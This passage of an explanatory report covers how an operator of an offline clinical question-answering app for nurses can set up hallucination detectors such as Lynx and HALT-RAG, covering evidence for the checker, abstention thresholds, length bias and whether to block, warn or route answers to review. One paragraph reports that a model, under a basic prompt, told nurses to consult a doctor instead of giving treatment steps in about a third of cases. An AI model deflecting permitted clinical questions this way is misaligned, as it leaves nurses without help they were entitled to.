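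An operator can avoid such flags by running a second search for the checker. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of assistants that answer from past conversations, the judge received the annotated evidence, the surrounding dialogue and extra passages from a keyword search. But an answer can then pass even if the passages it cites don't support it. For a nurse who wants to verify a dose, the checker should use the cited passages. A wider search is better for finding out whether an unsupported claim has any basis in the guidelines.

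More passages also bring more conflicts. GPT-5's review found 16 cases in which the guidelines disagreed. Under one guideline, a patient who vomits within three hours of taking emergency contraception should repeat the dose, while another sets the limit at two hours for the same pills. An answer that gives either figure contradicts one of the passages.

### Setting a threshold and declining to judge

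Lynx gives only a verdict, so an operator has no score on which to set a threshold. HALT-RAG, the NLI-based detector by Goswami and Kurra, gives a calibrated probability that an answer is unfaithful. It can therefore also abstain, which means declining to judge answers with probabilities in an uncertain middle range. The operator chooses the coverage, the share of answers that the detector must judge, and the range follows from that. Goswami and Kurra tested a coverage of about 90%. The recall figures with abstention below follow from their precision and F1 scores:

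| HaluEval task | Coverage | Precision, without → with abstention | Recall, without → with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 89.4% | 71.2% → 79.8% | 85% → 77% |
| Question answering | 90.6% | 98.4% → 99.8% | 97% → 96% |
| Dialogue | 90.2% | 70.6% → 78.3% | 78% → 67% |

Letting the detector abstain reduced false alarms on summaries and dialogue, but the detector also caught fewer unfaithful answers. It gave no verdict on a tenth of the answers, and someone still has to deal with those.

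These results may not carry over to a working system. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors, and *HaluEval* (2023) states that the quality of those errors depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions. The source documents are also clean and relevant, unlike many search results.

Length is also a concern because HALT-RAG uses it as an input. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than right ones. In its tests on general questions, the average length of a Mistral model's answers predicted errors better than four of five dedicated detectors. Unfaithful answers are also longer in the financial test set that Chen and colleagues examined. A detector trained on such data can learn to treat length as a sign of unfaithfulness, and would then flag long, faithful answers from a model like Qwen.

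Abstention helped much less in a test on RAGTruth in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which used a different detector to withhold the answers with the weakest support. Withholding 20% of the answers raised the share of faithful answers among the rest from 65.1% to only 67.4%, and withholding half raised it to 76.0%. These figures measure the quality of the remaining answers, not the precision of the flags, so they aren't directly comparable with HALT-RAG's.

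The threshold also has to suit the operator's own answers. If 4% of answers were unfaithful, about the confirmed rate across Ren Yi's test, HALT-RAG's precision on summaries without abstention would fall from 71% to about 9%. Changing the search can also change what a score means. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) found this for scores based on a model's word probabilities, which depend on how much of the answer the retrieved passages cover.

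Ren Yi looked for a simple signal for when the app should ignore its retrieved passages. The similarity score from the search separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones with an AUC of 0.72. But in a test of 300 questions with Gemma 3n, the score was no better than chance at predicting whether the passages would improve the answer.

### Block, warn or send to a person

With the app's prompt, blocking every answer that Lynx flagged would remove about 4% of Gemma 4's answers, and a quarter of those had only left something out or declined to answer. Blocking every answer that fails GPT-5's stricter standard would remove about 23%, a serious loss for this app. With the basic prompt, Gemma 4 had told nurses to consult a doctor instead of giving treatment steps in 32.7% of the Kenyan cases, and Ren Yi rewrote the prompt to reduce this to 3.2%. Blocking makes more sense for a narrow class of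 claims, such as drug doses that contradict the cited passage.

A warning leaves the answer available and suits answers with unsupported additions, many of which may be true. It is most useful if it marks the doubtful statement and shows the closest passage, so the nurse doesn't have to reread the whole answer. Lynx gives one verdict per answer, so the operator would need to split the answer into claims or find the doubtful statement in Lynx's written reasoning.

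If staff can review answers, the operator can set the threshold according to how many they have time to check. *RAGScope* (2026) suggests sending the riskiest 10% of answers to a reviewer, or automatically accepting only the safest 50%. It also recommends regularly checking a sample of accepted answers. This matters because, in Ren Yi's second estimate, nearly all the possible errors were in answers that Lynx had passed.

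In an offline clinic, the nurse is the only reviewer. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people who could see a language model's response while answering questions were right about 71% to 81% of the time when the response was correct, and markedly less often when it was wrong. A nurse who sees only a fluent wrong answer may therefore accept it, so the app should show the guideline passage next to any statement it flags.
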